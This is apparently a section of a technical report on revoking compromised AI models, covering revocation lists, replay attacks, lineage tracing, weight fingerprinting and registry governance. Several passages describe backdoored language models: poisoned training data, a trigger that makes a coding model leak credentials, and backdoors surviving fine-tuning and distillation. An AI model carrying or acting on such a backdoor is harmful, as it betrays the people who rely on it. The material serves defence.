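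The maximum lifetime of other web certificates is getting shorter too. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* describes a cut from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and to 47 by 2029.

Short-lived certificates work differently for models than for websites. A website needs a current certificate each time someone visits, but a publisher signs a model once, and with Sigstore the signature can still be verified after the certificate expires.

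The equivalent for a model would be a signed endorsement that expires. The laboratory could make its endorsement of version 1.0 valid for a week, renew it every few days, and stop renewing it to revoke the model. An attacker who blocked the hospital's connection could then make a sound model unusable, but couldn't keep a revoked one acceptable for more than a week. The laboratory would have to renew the endorsement for as long as anyone used the model, and if it went bankrupt, its sound models would stop passing the check.

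### W3C Bitstring Status Lists

*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes a compact revocation list for verifiable credentials, the format that Barclay and colleagues used for model records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted it as a web standard in May 2025. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long string of bits. A 0 at that position means the credential is still valid, and a 1 means the issuer has revoked it.

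The list has at least 131,072 positions, or 16 KB before compression. If only a few credentials are revoked, almost all the bits are 0 and the list compresses to a few hundred bytes. The issuer can use a separate list to mark credentials as suspended, and can lift a suspension later but not a revocation. The laboratory could suspend a model's credential while it investigated a suspected backdoor.

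A verifier downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the verifier is checking. This works only if the issuer is honest, because a dishonest one could give each credential its own list and watch who downloads it. Longley and colleagues recommend that verifiers keep copies of the list and that issuers distribute it through servers they don't operate.

For models, the weakness is that only a position number links the list to the thing it describes. If the laboratory revoked its own credential for version 1.0, another company's credential for the same files would stay valid. Revocation by digest would prevent this. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a similar format that the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing for other kinds of signed tokens.

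### How long can a revoked record remain acceptable?

Longley and colleagues distinguish between two times in a status list. The validity period sets how long anyone may rely on the list. The "time to live" sets how soon a verifier should try to fetch a newer one, and it can't extend the validity period. They recommend no particular values for either. Confusing the two times can considerably lengthen the delay before a user learns of a revocation.

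Suppose a registry issues a list of revoked models every six hours, starting at midnight, and each list is valid for 24 hours. At one minute past midnight, a laboratory revokes a model. The revocation first appears in the 6:00 list, but a hospital that still holds the midnight list can accept the model until that list expires at the next midnight, so the exposure window is up to 24 hours.

Now suppose that the hospital's software keeps each list for 24 hours from download and ignores the expiry date after that. If it downloads the midnight list at 5:59, it will accept the model until 5:59 the next day, almost 30 hours after the decision. If $P$ is the time between lists, $V$ the validity period and $C$ the time for which the software keeps a list after download, the two windows are

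$$W_{\text{issue}} = V = 24 \text{ hours}, \qquad W_{\text{download}} = P + C = 6 + 24 = 30 \text{ hours}.$$

The 30-hour figure holds only if the server always supplies its newest list. An attacker who controls the connection could supply the midnight list just before it expires, and software that checked the expiry date only at download would keep using that list for another day.

| The hospital's rule | Longest delay with an honest server | Longest delay if an attacker replays old lists |
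|---|---|---|
| Download every 6 hours and never use a list more than 24 hours old | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Download every 24 hours and check the expiry date only then | 30 hours | 48 hours |

The software should therefore measure a list's age from the time of issue. A shorter validity period would reduce the exposure further but make the hospital more dependent on the registry. Under the rule in the first row, the hospital's list is up to 12 hours old when an outage begins, so the list may expire only 12 hours into the outage. With a one-hour validity period, a short fault at the registry could leave every user without a valid list.

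Reducing the window to minutes achieves little if publishers take days to discover an attack. In the invented example, eight days passed between the signing of version 1.1 and the discovery of the takeover, so cutting the window from 24 hours to one would save 23 hours out of about nine days. The hospital would gain more from making sure that its software checks models that are already running. If the software checks only when a model starts, a server that loaded version 1.1 on 15 June could run it for months, even if its revocation list is up to date.

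### How TUF exposes old information

An attacker who replays an old list doesn't need to forge anything, because its signature is genuine. The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its keys, has two roles that help verifiers detect this. Suppose a registry used TUF to distribute its list of revoked models. It would sign three kinds of file, with keys that the root file names:

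1. The targets file contains the digest of the current revocation list.
2. The snapshot file contains the current version number of every targets file.
3. The timestamp file contains the digest and version number of the current snapshot. A server signs a new one automatically at short intervals, for instance daily.

The hospital's program downloads the timestamp file first and works back to the revocation list. In a freeze attack on 21 June, an attacker who controls the hospital's connection sends the program all the files from 19 June, which predate the revocation. Every signature is valid, but the timestamp file expired on 20 June, so the program detects that the files are out of date.

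The attacker might instead send an unexpired file that is older than one the hospital already has. The program stores the highest version numbers it has seen and rejects anything lower. It also rejects an old targets file combined with a new snapshot, because the targets file's version number doesn't match the one listed in the snapshot.

The Update Framework (TUF) acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can still block updates. The hospital's program will detect the blocking, but TUF leaves the response to the software that uses it.

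The server needs constant access to the timestamp key, so that key is easier to steal than the offline ones. The Update Framework describes the risk as minimal because a thief can't use the key to approve malicious files. That is reasonable for software updates but less reassuring for revocation, where the attacker may only want to hide a notice. A thief with the timestamp key could keep certifying an old snapshot as current until the snapshot expired. The registry should therefore give the snapshot and targets files fairly short lifetimes too.

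Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures the most controversial part of TUF and describes the attacks they prevent as a narrow threat. The signatures are a burden for a small project that rarely releases anything. That burden is easier to justify for a revocation service, because an attacker who hides new information from users defeats the service's purpose.

### Should the hospital fail open or closed?

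The hospital has to decide what its software does when it can't get a current list. The software can refuse the model, which is called failing closed, or accept it and perhaps warn someone, which is called failing open.

Failing closed is the natural choice for security, since an attacker could otherwise keep a revoked model in use just by blocking the list. But the hospital uses this model to sort patients by urgency. If it refuses a sound model on a busy night, nurses have to sort every patient by hand, and a very sick patient may wait longer. Anyone able to disrupt the registry could cause this at every hospital that uses it.

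Let $p$ be the probability that the laboratory has revoked the model, given that the hospital can't get a current list. Let $H$ be the harm from using a revoked model for a day, and $D$ the harm from going without a sound one for a day. Refusing the model is better if

$$pH > (1-p)D.$$

If $H$ is 1,000 times $D$, the hospital should refuse the model when $p$ is above about 0.1%. Suppose that the laboratory revokes the hospital's current version about once in ten years, and that an ordinary fault makes the hospital miss one day of lists. Then $p$ is about 1 in 3,650, or 0.03%, so the hospital should keep using the model. $p$ grows as the outage continues and reaches 0.11% on the fourth day, when the hospital should stop.

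These numbers are invented, and deliberate attacks could easily change the answer. If one outage in 500 were an attempt to hide a revocation, that alone would add 0.2 percentage points to $p$, and the hospital should refuse the model on the first day. The hospital can't measure this proportion, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making the decision.

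Some designs decide whether to fail open or closed according to the possible consequences. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program that checks for revocation immediately before it carries out an AI agent's change to computer infrastructure. For the two most consequential classes of action, the program fails closed, blocking the change if it can't complete the check. This works well for a change such as opening a firewall, which somebody can usually make later. It is a poor guide for the triage model, because refusing to use that model can also have serious consequences.

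The hospital can set different rules for installing a model and for continuing to use one. Refusing to install a new version without a current list causes little disruption, because the old version still works. For a model already in use, the software could allow a short grace period and alert staff at once. The hospital should also keep an earlier version ready and make sure nurses can still work without either version. A good replacement lowers $D$, which makes failing closed much easier to accept.

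### Devices without a connection

Some devices never connect to the internet, so someone has to bring them revocation lists on a USB stick or similar medium. If a technician visits every 30 days, each list has to remain valid for at least 30 days, or it will expire before the next visit. The exposure window is then also at least 30 days, and no cryptographic technique can shorten it.

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (October 2026), Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested updates on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, with its software cut off from any network. The device ran a language model that answered questions from a stored collection of documents. The updates were signed "knowledge packs" containing new documents and a search index, but a device could check an updated model in much the same way.

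They compared two verifiers. A basic one checked that a trusted key had signed the pack and that the files matched their digests. A layered one also checked the pack's sequence number, expiry date, signing key and compatibility with the device's search software. Both rejected a pack signed with an unknown key, a pack with an altered passage and a pack with the wrong index. The basic verifier accepted the other six attacks, and the layered one rejected them all:

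| Attack that passed the basic checks | Why the layered verifier rejected it |
|---|---|
| An older pack | Its sequence number was not higher than the installed one |
| The current version, issued again | Its sequence number was not higher than the installed one |
| An expired pack | The expiry date had passed |
| A pack for different search software | It was incompatible with the device |
| A pack signed with a revoked key | The device listed that key as revoked |
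| A pack signed with a revoked key but labelled with the current key's name | The signature did not match the current key |

The extra checks added almost no time, with a median of 4.55 milliseconds against 4.53 for the basic ones. The layered verifier rejected all nine attacks, as expected, since its designers had included a check for each. The last row is more informative because their first version of the verifier accepted that attack.

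The manifest of each pack named the key that had supposedly signed it. Let $T$ be the keys stored on the device, including an old one that the publisher had revoked, and $R$ the revoked keys. If the manifest $m$ names key $d$ and has signature $\sigma$, the first version accepted the pack when

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k, m, \sigma) \text{ accepts for some } k \in T, \quad \text{and} \quad d \notin R.$$

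The two conditions could apply to different keys. An attacker with the revoked key could sign a pack and name the current key in the manifest. The signature check succeeded with the revoked key, and the revocation check succeeded with the current one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review and changed the rule to

$$d \in T, \quad d \notin R, \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(d, m, \sigma) \text{ accepts}.$$

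They then added the attack to their tests and reran all the update-security tests. The same mistake could easily occur in software that checks models, particularly if one component verifies signatures and another looks up revocations. The second component has to receive the key that verified the signature, not a name that the attacker may have written.

Several protections depend on conditions that the study did not test. An attacker who could reset the device's stored sequence number could install an old pack. The expiry check relies on the device's clock, and a clock set to last year would make an expired pack look current. Sequence numbers would still stop the device from replacing its pack with an older one, but without a reliable clock the device couldn't tell that someone was withholding newer packs.

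### Receiving a revocation and acting on it

In a large organisation, the system that receives a revocation is often not the one that has to act on it. A hospital group might have a central server that downloads the revocation list and eight other servers that run the model. The central server could store the notice while some of the others kept using the revoked version 1.1.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured a gap of this kind. Their October 2026 paper concerns AI agents' permission to use tools, such as writing files or changing a database, and not the revocation of models. In their system, programs called gateways check each request before it reaches a tool. They divide a revocation into six stages:

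| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse requests |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken place during a set period |

The system ran on 16 rented cloud machines, with two receivers that each passed notices to four gateways. The main test blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways but left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation as usual, but its four gateways never received it. They accepted 112 of the 225 requests in each round, and all 112 changed a real file or database.

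The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of machines. The gateways refused every request when the connection worked normally, and again after Liu and colleagues restored it. The 112 requests were exactly those assigned to the four isolated gateways, so the 49.78% figure follows from the layout of the test and doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

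Liu and colleagues also tested an AI agent that could choose its next step after each result. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later requests. When the revocation stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 more requests, which caused 145 changes.

Their general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Someone who can see only the first four stages, C0 to C3, sees the same evidence whether or not the gateways are enforcing the revocation. They therefore need a report from each gateway and, ideally, independent evidence that the forbidden actions have stopped. In a check of eight test cases, a rule that treated the revocation as complete once the notice was stored was wrong in seven.

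The same reasoning should apply to models, although nobody appears to have run a comparable test. After a revocation, the hospital group could require each server to report the digests of the models it has loaded, and assume that any server that doesn't reply may still be running version 1.1. Liu and colleagues' method covers only gateways that the organisation has registered in advance. A hospital's inventory has the same limit, so it would miss a copy of version 1.1 that a researcher had saved on a laptop.

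## What happens to copies and derived models after a revocation?

If a researcher saved version 1.1 on a laptop, the copy will keep working after the laboratory revokes that version. A revocation affects only software that checks for it, and any compatible program can load the weights without checking. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge that a model's original developer can't control every copy or later modification.

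Users who want to obey a revocation can still miss it if they run a derived model, which is one made from another model. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, merging combines the weights of two or more models, and distillation trains a new model to imitate an older one. Like quantization, each produces a new weights file with a new digest. Suppose the laboratory revokes version 1.0 in July because of the backdoor in its weights. A clinic running a quantized copy could look up its own file's digest in the revocation list, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that its model is sound.

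Many people fine-tune a model by training a small file of changes, called an adapter, and loading it together with the original weights. These models are an exception, because software that checks every file it loads will find the revoked digest of the original weights. If somebody combines the adapter and the weights into one file, that file has a different digest, so the software no longer finds a match.

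### Lineage records

A lineage record is a signed record in which a derived model's publisher names the digest of its parent. A merged model has at least two parents. The hospital's software can look up its own model in the revocation list, then the parents, then their parents, until it reaches models that someone trained from scratch. If $\mathrm{Anc}(x)$ is the set of all ancestors of model $x$ and $R$ is the set of revoked models, the software flags $x$ when

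$$(\{x\} \cup \mathrm{Anc}(x)) \cap R \neq \emptyset.$$

A derived model's record has to include the digest that the laboratory would revoke. If the parent model has a backdoor, the laboratory would revoke the digest of its weights file. Someone checking a record that lists only the root digest of the parent's folder would therefore miss the revocation, unless the record came with the parent's manifest.

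The hospital needs only its own model's chain of records to find the model's ancestors. Warning everyone who built on version 1.0 is harder for the laboratory, because it has to search other publishers' records for that version's digest and then repeat the search with the digest of each model it finds.

CoSAI defines three maturity levels for model signing. At the first, the publisher signs each model as a sealed package with no stated history. The second, "signature chaining and lineage", links each model's signature to those of the models and other components it depends on. The third adds detailed claims that software can check against an organisation's rules. CoSAI wants publishers to sign every model they produce, including fine-tuned, distilled and quantized ones. A user who has verified a model and then adapts it can copy the verified information into the new model's record.

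Safronov and colleagues' TAIBOM scheme extends these links to data and code. Its signed records connect a model's weights to the datasets, training program and configuration that produced them. If the laboratory finds harmful documents in dataset S, it can look for every model whose record lists S. The records for code also list known software vulnerabilities, so an organisation can find the models it trained with a faulty program.

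TAIBOM does not yet have a procedure for withdrawing the attestations that depend on a poisoned dataset, or for rebuilding the chain without it, and Safronov and colleagues leave this to future work. They also suggest that publishers of very large datasets could hash only a sample of the data to save time. This is risky, because an attacker who knew which parts were sampled could alter the rest, and a few hundred harmful documents may be enough for a backdoor.

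### Tracing a defect through four derived models

Suppose four models descend directly from version 1.0, all with accurate lineage records. The hospital and a clinic each fine-tuned version 1.0 on their own data. A distributor made a quantized copy of it. A company merged version 1.0 with a clean model from another laboratory by averaging the two sets of weights.

A search for version 1.0's digest finds all four, but some may not have its defect. The table compares the backdoor in the weights with a harmful instruction in the template that prepares the model's input.

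| Derived model | Source of its template | If version 1.0's weights have a backdoor | If version 1.0's template is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's fine-tune | Version 1.0 | Suspend and re-test | Reject until the hospital replaces the template |
| Clinic's fine-tune | The clinic | Suspend and re-test | Clear |
| Quantized copy | Version 1.0 | Reject | Reject until the distributor replaces the template |
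| Merged model | The clean model | Suspend and re-test | Clear |

A harmful template is the easier fault to trace, because each user can compare their template with the revoked one.

The backdoor probably survives in the quantized copy, since quantization is meant to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. There is little point in testing that copy when the distributor can quantize a sound version 1.2 instead.

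Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, but users can't count on it. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which researchers altered a model's weights so that a backdoor survived later fine-tuning. In a 2024 study it cites, behaviours that depended on a trigger persisted through several kinds of safety training, and in a third, specially built backdoors passed from one model to another through distillation. The paper rightly adds that these studies don't show that every trait survives every change.

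In the merged model, part of the harmful change remains. Let $\theta_s$ be the weights that version 1.0 would have had without the harmful documents, $\delta$ the change those documents caused, and $\theta_c$ the weights of the clean model. The average is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_s + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_s + \theta_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta.$$

Half of the change is still there, but a model's behaviour doesn't vary in proportion to its weights. The backdoor might still work or it might do nothing, so the company has to test the model.

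Re-testing is worthwhile mainly if the laboratory knows the trigger. The hospital can then give its model the same questions with and without the trigger and compare the answers. If the answers don't differ, that is fairly good evidence that the trigger no longer works, though a variant of it might. If the laboratory knows only that someone planted harmful documents, a clean test result is very weak evidence that the model is safe. In that case, the hospital should reject its model and repeat the fine-tuning on version 1.2, which normally costs far less than the original training.

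Some defects do not require re-testing the derived models. If the laboratory had misreported version 1.0's test score, none of the four models would inherit the error, because each needs its own test anyway. If dataset S contained patient records that the laboratory had no permission to use, all four models would be affected, and no test of their behaviour could clear them. If the laboratory revokes only the tampered version 1.1, all four can be cleared at once because their lineage records list version 1.0 as the parent.

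However, a derived model can be compromised even when its parent is sound. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers ran the altered model in a coding tool, it disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. An attacker could publish such a model with an accurate lineage record, and revoking the parent would be neither justified nor useful.

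### Missing and false lineage

The search finds only derived models whose publishers named the parent. Cisco, the network equipment company, points out that a publisher can claim in a model card to have trained a model from scratch when the model is a modified copy.

Missing lineage is probably more common than false lineage, since many organisations keep poor records of how they changed a model. CoSAI expects that some models will lack detailed records, and recommends that lineage systems verify whatever is available. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A publisher that trained a model from scratch should say so in the lineage record. Otherwise, a user who sees no parent listed can't tell whether the model had none or the publisher left it out.

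Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution also defines when one model derives from another. A chain of steps, such as fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation, must connect their trained weights. A shared architecture, tokenizer or training dataset is not enough. When the evidence is unclear, Cisco treats the two models as independent, because a false accusation could lead to a licensing dispute or a needless security alert. That default is sensible for licensing but poor for a hospital that suspects a backdoor, because wrongly treating its model as independent of version 1.0 could leave the backdoor in use, while wrongly treating it as a descendant loses the hospital some time on testing.

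The definition is also too narrow for tracing poisoned data. Two models trained separately on dataset S count as independent, even though both may have learned from the harmful documents in it. TAIBOM's links to datasets would connect the two models.

### How Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares weights

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit (2026) is an open-source tool that looks for signs of shared origin in the models themselves, so it can be used without a publisher's cooperation. It first compares the two models' configuration files. If their architectures match closely enough, it reports a match without examining the weights. Otherwise it calculates five measures of similarity:

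- **Embedding geometry.** Each token has a list of numbers, called an embedding. The tool compares the angles between embeddings in one model with the angles in the other.
- **Embedding lengths.** It compares how the sizes of the embeddings are distributed.
- **Normalization layers.** These small layers keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
- **Layer sizes.** The tool compares how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer.
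- **Layer weights.** It compares the weights in corresponding layers.

The final score is a weighted average,

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the result of each measure and $w_i$ its importance. The tool leaves out any measure it can't calculate, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers.

Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. With a threshold of 0.70, the tool classified 107 pairs (96.4%) correctly. It found every ordinary fine-tuned and quantized model, including those another organisation had released under a new name. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model to four layers or completely rebuilding the vocabulary.

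That explanation seems incomplete. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which are consistent with three missed relationships and one false match. An extreme change to a model can't explain why the tool matched it with an unrelated one.

The results are probably somewhat optimistic too. Cisco used the same 111 pairs to set the importance of each measure, according to the documentation for its *Model Provenance Kit*. A fairer test would use pairs that played no part in the tool's design. Cisco also doesn't list any deliberately disguised models among its test cases, although it counts such disguise as a threat in its definition of provenance.

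The architecture shortcut could also report a false match between two models that different laboratories trained from scratch using the same design. The documentation labels a close architectural match a "Confirmed Match", but Cisco's own definition excludes shared architecture as evidence of derivation. The tool did correctly separate Llama 2 from Open LLaMA, an independent reproduction, so this error doesn't always occur. Someone tracing a backdoor should still check the score for the weights, which the tool reports separately.

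Even a low error rate produces many false matches in a large search. Suppose the laboratory compares version 1.0 with 100,000 models, of which 20 are its descendants. At the rates in Cisco's test, the tool would find about 19 of the descendants but would also flag one in 56 of the unrelated models, or about 1,785. Only about one flagged model in 95 would be a descendant. The true proportion may well be higher, because Cisco chose difficult pairs and a single false match is a weak basis for an error rate. But the laboratory should use the results to decide which models to investigate, not which to revoke.

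Cisco's tool comes with fingerprints of about 150 well-known base models, so the laboratory would have to supply version 1.0 for comparison. If the laboratory deletes every copy after finding the backdoor, it can no longer recognise descendants whose publishers hid their origin.

Other methods need only a model's outputs, so they can be used when a company keeps the weights secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* compares the outputs of two models with those of unrelated ones. On benchmarks with more than 600 models, it had 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of possible ancestors that should contain all the true ones at a chosen confidence level. It was tested on 455 models with up to three generations of descent, but none had more than 3 billion parameters.

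### Similarity scores and signed claims

A lineage record names a model's parent, and its signer is responsible for that claim. A similarity score between two models has an error rate, and it doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. Chang and colleagues therefore describe a fingerprint as a detection signal, not as proof of derivation.

Their own study shows how hard it can be to judge a single model. They examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen models, and used Cisco's weight score to find the 15 models most similar to each one in a catalogue of 184. On average, Qwen models made up 20.9% of these neighbours for Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, and 11.9% for those that NVIDIA had trained from its own weights. However, individual models in both groups ranged from 7% to 33%. Comparing a model directly with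 a suspected parent should be more informative than counting neighbours, though it requires knowing which parent to suspect.

A score also can't replace a digest. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security. Cisco's tool would probably score the altered model and the original almost the same, even though their digests would differ.

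Similarity scores are most useful for checking claims. If a publisher signs a statement that it trained a model from scratch, but the model's weights closely resemble version 1.0's, the hospital has good reason to question the statement. Neither a signed statement nor a similarity score shows that the model inherited a particular defect, so the hospital would still have to check the model for the backdoor.

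### Encrypting the weights and controlling the key

A publisher who wants to be able to withdraw a model from users' machines can distribute only encrypted weights and keep the decryption key on a server. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* describes a version of this for trusted execution environments, in which the server releases the key only after it receives fresh evidence that the machine's hardware and software match the publisher's policy. The weights stay encrypted whenever they are outside the trusted execution environment.

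The machine has to decrypt the weights inside that environment because, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, running a model requires full access to them. The publisher therefore depends on the hardware and the serving software to keep the decrypted weights from leaving.

Interest in this approach comes mostly from the fear of theft, and revocation is a secondary use. Irregular, a security company, notes that a report from the research organisation RAND strongly recommends such hardware for models whose theft would pose significant risks.

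### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for releasing keys in this way, appeared in September 2026. Its developer, OPAQUE, sells confidential computing. The most detailed explanation, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, is by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique. No independent assessment seems to be public, so most of what follows rests on the vendor's account.

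The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved versions of the serving software. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key server both sign it. When the hospital's machine requests the model key, it must send fresh hardware evidence that includes a temporary public key. If the evidence matches the manifest, the server encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Someone who passed along another machine's evidence would receive an encrypted key they couldn't read.

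Siddique ran a small example of this decision. The server released a placeholder key for the approved software and refused it for a modified version. The evidence was synthetic, and the example loaded no model and used no protected hardware.

OPAQUE's test suite contains 91 checks, and the reference software passed them all. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* lists 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. According to Siddique, the checks cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, how the key is handled afterwards and the lineage of derived models.

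The checks use invented certificate roots instead of real chip manufacturers' roots, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them is good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but no evidence that a particular machine protects the weights. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it also ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. That would be a more relevant test, but it is also self-reported.

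### Can the publisher take back a key?

WCM requires a machine that has received the key to renew its permission at regular intervals. If it can't, it must stop running the model and wipe the key. Suppose the hospital's server renews every hour, most recently at 13:59, and the laboratory withdraws version 1.0 at 14:00. The server can keep using the model until 14:59. As with the expiring endorsements described earlier, an attacker who blocks the connection can't extend that deadline.

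But the laboratory relies on the hospital's software to discard the key, rather than taking it back itself. The hardware evidence helps because it shows that the server started with software the laboratory had approved. The software also needs a clock that the machine's owner can't stop, or the hour might never end. Siddique warns that the reference software's change of state doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory, and that approved software with a function for exporting the weights could still export them.

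No renewal rule can stop an attacker who has already extracted the key or copied the decrypted weights. Help Net Security adds that a valid signature can't distinguish an authorised hardware key from one an attacker has extracted from a chip. Someone who extracted a hardware key using the physical attacks described earlier could therefore obtain the model key on an unprotected machine.

Encrypting the weights of version 1.0 would not help if the laboratory has already published them openly, because every existing copy would stay readable. Encrypting a new model would also prevent outsiders from examining its weights, and Cisco's tool finds hidden descendants by examining weights. If the key server failed or its operator refused to renew the hospital's permission, the triage model would stop within the hour even if nothing was wrong with it.

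## Who should run the registry and decide on revocation?

In July, the laboratory finds the backdoor in version 1.0 and signs a notice revoking the model. Suppose a security company had signed its own notice a week earlier, while the laboratory still insisted that the model was sound. The hospital's software can verify both signatures, and a transparency log can show when each notice appeared. But no calculation can determine whether the security company should have the power to revoke another organisation's model, so the hospital, or someone acting for it, has to decide whose notices to accept.

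Running a registry and deciding on revocations are separate jobs that different organisations can do. For web certificates, the CA/Browser Forum writes the rules, certificate authorities revoke individual certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to accept. In November 2024, Google's Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority. Entrust's signatures were still mathematically sound, but after its repeated failures to follow the rules, Google no longer trusted it to issue certificates properly.

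### Four possible operators

The table compares four organisations that could run a model registry and decide on revocations. The speeds are rough judgements because nobody runs such a service for models yet.

| Operator | Independence | Access to evidence | Speed | Exposure to pressure | If it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | None, as it judges its own work | Best, including training data and staff | Minutes, if willing | Customers, investors and fear of lawsuits | Nobody can revoke its models |
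| Model hub | Good, unless it also publishes models or depends on a few publishers | Files, uploads and account activity | Minutes on its own site | Owners, large publishers and courts | Models and records may disappear together |
| Industry consortium | Moderate, as its members compete | Whatever members hand over | Days or weeks | Its largest funders | Members can carry on with copies |
| Public authority | Good towards companies, weaker towards its government | Can compel disclosure | Weeks or months, except in emergencies | Ministers and lobbyists | A law can name a successor |

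The laboratory knows the most about version 1.0. Nobody else can easily search its training data for harmful documents or find out who added them. It also has the most to lose from a revocation, so it may delay one. When a publisher withdraws its own model, the hospital has good reason to believe the notice, because few companies damage their own product without a reason. The notice may still be misleading if an intruder is using the publisher's account, or if the company is retiring a sound free model to sell a new one. The choice of operator matters most when the publisher refuses to act or no longer exists.

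A hub has the best evidence about a stolen account, because it records who uploaded which file and from where, but it has little evidence about poisoned training data. A consortium limits the influence of any one company, but its members would probably act cautiously, because if they jointly withdrew a rival's model, the rival could accuse them of breaking competition law.

A public authority can bind companies that never agreed to its rules, but public funding can lapse. In April 2025, the US government extended its contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list of software vulnerabilities, within a day of the contract's expiry. Any operator can prepare for closure by letting others copy its log and by naming a successor's key in advance. Without that key, the copies would preserve old revocations, but nobody could issue new ones that users' software would accept.

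The authority could get better evidence by running the training itself. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer agency could back a platform like AIBoMGen, and that a compliance program could periodically scan every finished training job and judge whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. If the authority ran the platform, it would already have the datasets and logs when someone reported a backdoor, but only for models trained there.

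### Government registries

McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the national registry with as little outsourcing as possible. They warn against outsourcing by pointing to the reliance on private credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis and to Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. They also expect a government that does the work itself to develop technical expertise it will need later.

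Most of the registry would be confidential, because information about a model's design could help competitors and test results could show criminals how to misuse the model. The public would get a search page showing only whether a developer had registered a particular model. Registered models would have a unique identifier, a digital certificate and a logo that developers could display.

Enforcement would rely mainly on requiring companies to check the registry before using a model, much as US pharmacies have to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Companies that didn't check and developers that didn't register would face fines. McKernon and colleagues prefer this approach because it needs fewer government inspectors, and they suggest giving companies 6 to 12 months to prepare.

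Registration would not mean the government had approved the model. Developers would report the results of any tests they had done, but would not have to pass any. A model with a backdoor could therefore be properly registered, and could stay registered after someone found the backdoor. McKernon and colleagues describe one version of the public mark as a verifiable "stamp of approval", which could easily mislead a hospital into thinking somebody had examined the model.

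The proposal has no procedure for revoking a model. The government could add one by giving each entry a digest and a status such as "registered", "suspended" or "revoked". The existing duty to check the registry would then oblige companies to stop using a revoked model. But confidentiality would cause a problem, because a hospital that saw the word "revoked" without a reason couldn't tell whether the fault affected its own use of the model. The registry would also be limited to highly capable models, so a small one built for sorting patients would probably fall outside it.

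### A certificate that permits one use

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes giving an authority the stronger power to issue signed certificates, each allowing an organisation to use an AI system for one purpose in one jurisdiction. A hospital using a model to sort patients would need one certificate, and a bank using the same model to assess loans would need another.

The authority would give each use five scores from 0 to 100, for risk ($R$), alignment with human goals ($A$), effects on third parties ($E$), human control ($C$) and the quality of its records ($T$). It would approve the use if

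$$\min(R, A, E, C, T) \ge \tau_{J,U},$$

where $\tau_{J,U}$ is the threshold for jurisdiction $J$ and purpose $U$. In general the threshold can differ for each score. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval also has to reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 and the hospital scores 82, 88, 79, 74 and 91. It passes on these figures, but if the true score for human control could be anywhere from 68 to 80, the authority refuses the certificate.

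Taking the lowest score prevents a hospital from making up for poor human control with excellent records. But Saparning defines risk and third-party effects as amounts of harm, so the formula as written would require every system to be at least somewhat dangerous. The formula makes sense only if a high score for these two means little harm.

Each certificate would contain its scope, any conditions, an expiry date, its revocation status and a digest of the evidence behind the decision. The authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if regulators raised the threshold. A higher threshold could mean that the hospital lost its certificate even if its model had not changed. A public log would record each revocation.

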